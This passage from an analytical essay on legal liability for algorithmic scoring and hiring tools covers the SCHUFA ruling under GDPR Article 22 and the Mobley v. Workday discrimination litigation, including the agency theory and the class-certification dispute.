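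The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. With some exceptions, this article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people are usually entitled to safeguards, and they can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

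The court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court took that description from the German court that referred the case. For any other score, someone would have to establish again, from the facts, whether lenders or employers draw strongly on it.

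In the notation used earlier, the legal status of f depends on h. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and only information when another bank treats it as one factor among many. It doesn't matter whether the reliance is deserved, because a bank that sensibly follows a highly accurate score draws on it as strongly as one that follows a poor score out of habit.

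A provider that blames users for relying too heavily on its score may therefore make its own position worse, since heavy reliance turns the score into a decision. A bank does not escape responsibility by blaming the score either. The ruling was about SCHUFA's role, but a bank that automatically refuses loans based on a score could be making an automated decision of its own.

The ruling also limits what a company can achieve by adding a human reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under the GDPR, because even an aware and competent reviewer may base the decision mostly on the score. It is less clear that the ruling would reach a company that only sells software for employers to run on their own applicants' data. SCHUFA processed people's data itself, while such a company usually has no control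 over the processing. The ruling gives people ways to question a score but does not establish that the score is biased.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case against a company whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools reflected employers' biases and learned from biased data.

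Workday replied that the federal laws on job discrimination covered employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin accepted part of this argument in January 2024 but let Mobley revise his complaint. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, the court later asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. An employer that didn't know about the filter would not have intended to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor, the only party that intended to discriminate might escape liability.

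In July 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because the relevant laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage" (Law and the Workplace, 2024). She allowed the disparate impact claims to go forward. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

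A weakness of the agency theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the party it represents, and an employer can hardly control the inner workings of a vendor's algorithm. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the theory with a doctrine called "Functional Control Inversion", which it links to Lin's reasoning.

Under the ruling, a vendor cannot get such a case dismissed merely by pointing out that it is not the employer. An employer still cannot avoid liability by handing the screening to a vendor, because the law covers agents in addition to employers. But at the dismissal stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, and it has not yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

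In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because it is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

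Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also contends that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

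One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds because most job applications fail anyway. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But if employers rejected 95% of older applicants without the feature and 98% with it, almost everyone would report a rejection from both kinds of employer, even though the feature had cut their chance of success from 5% to 2%. Testing for such an effect would require rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages.

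The argument about customers' choices is stronger. The same model could cause a large disparity at a company whose recruiters follow it and none at one whose recruiters ignore it. The plaintiffs can reply that a fault in a shared model is still one fault, and that thousands of separate lawsuits would be a poor way to examine it. Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.
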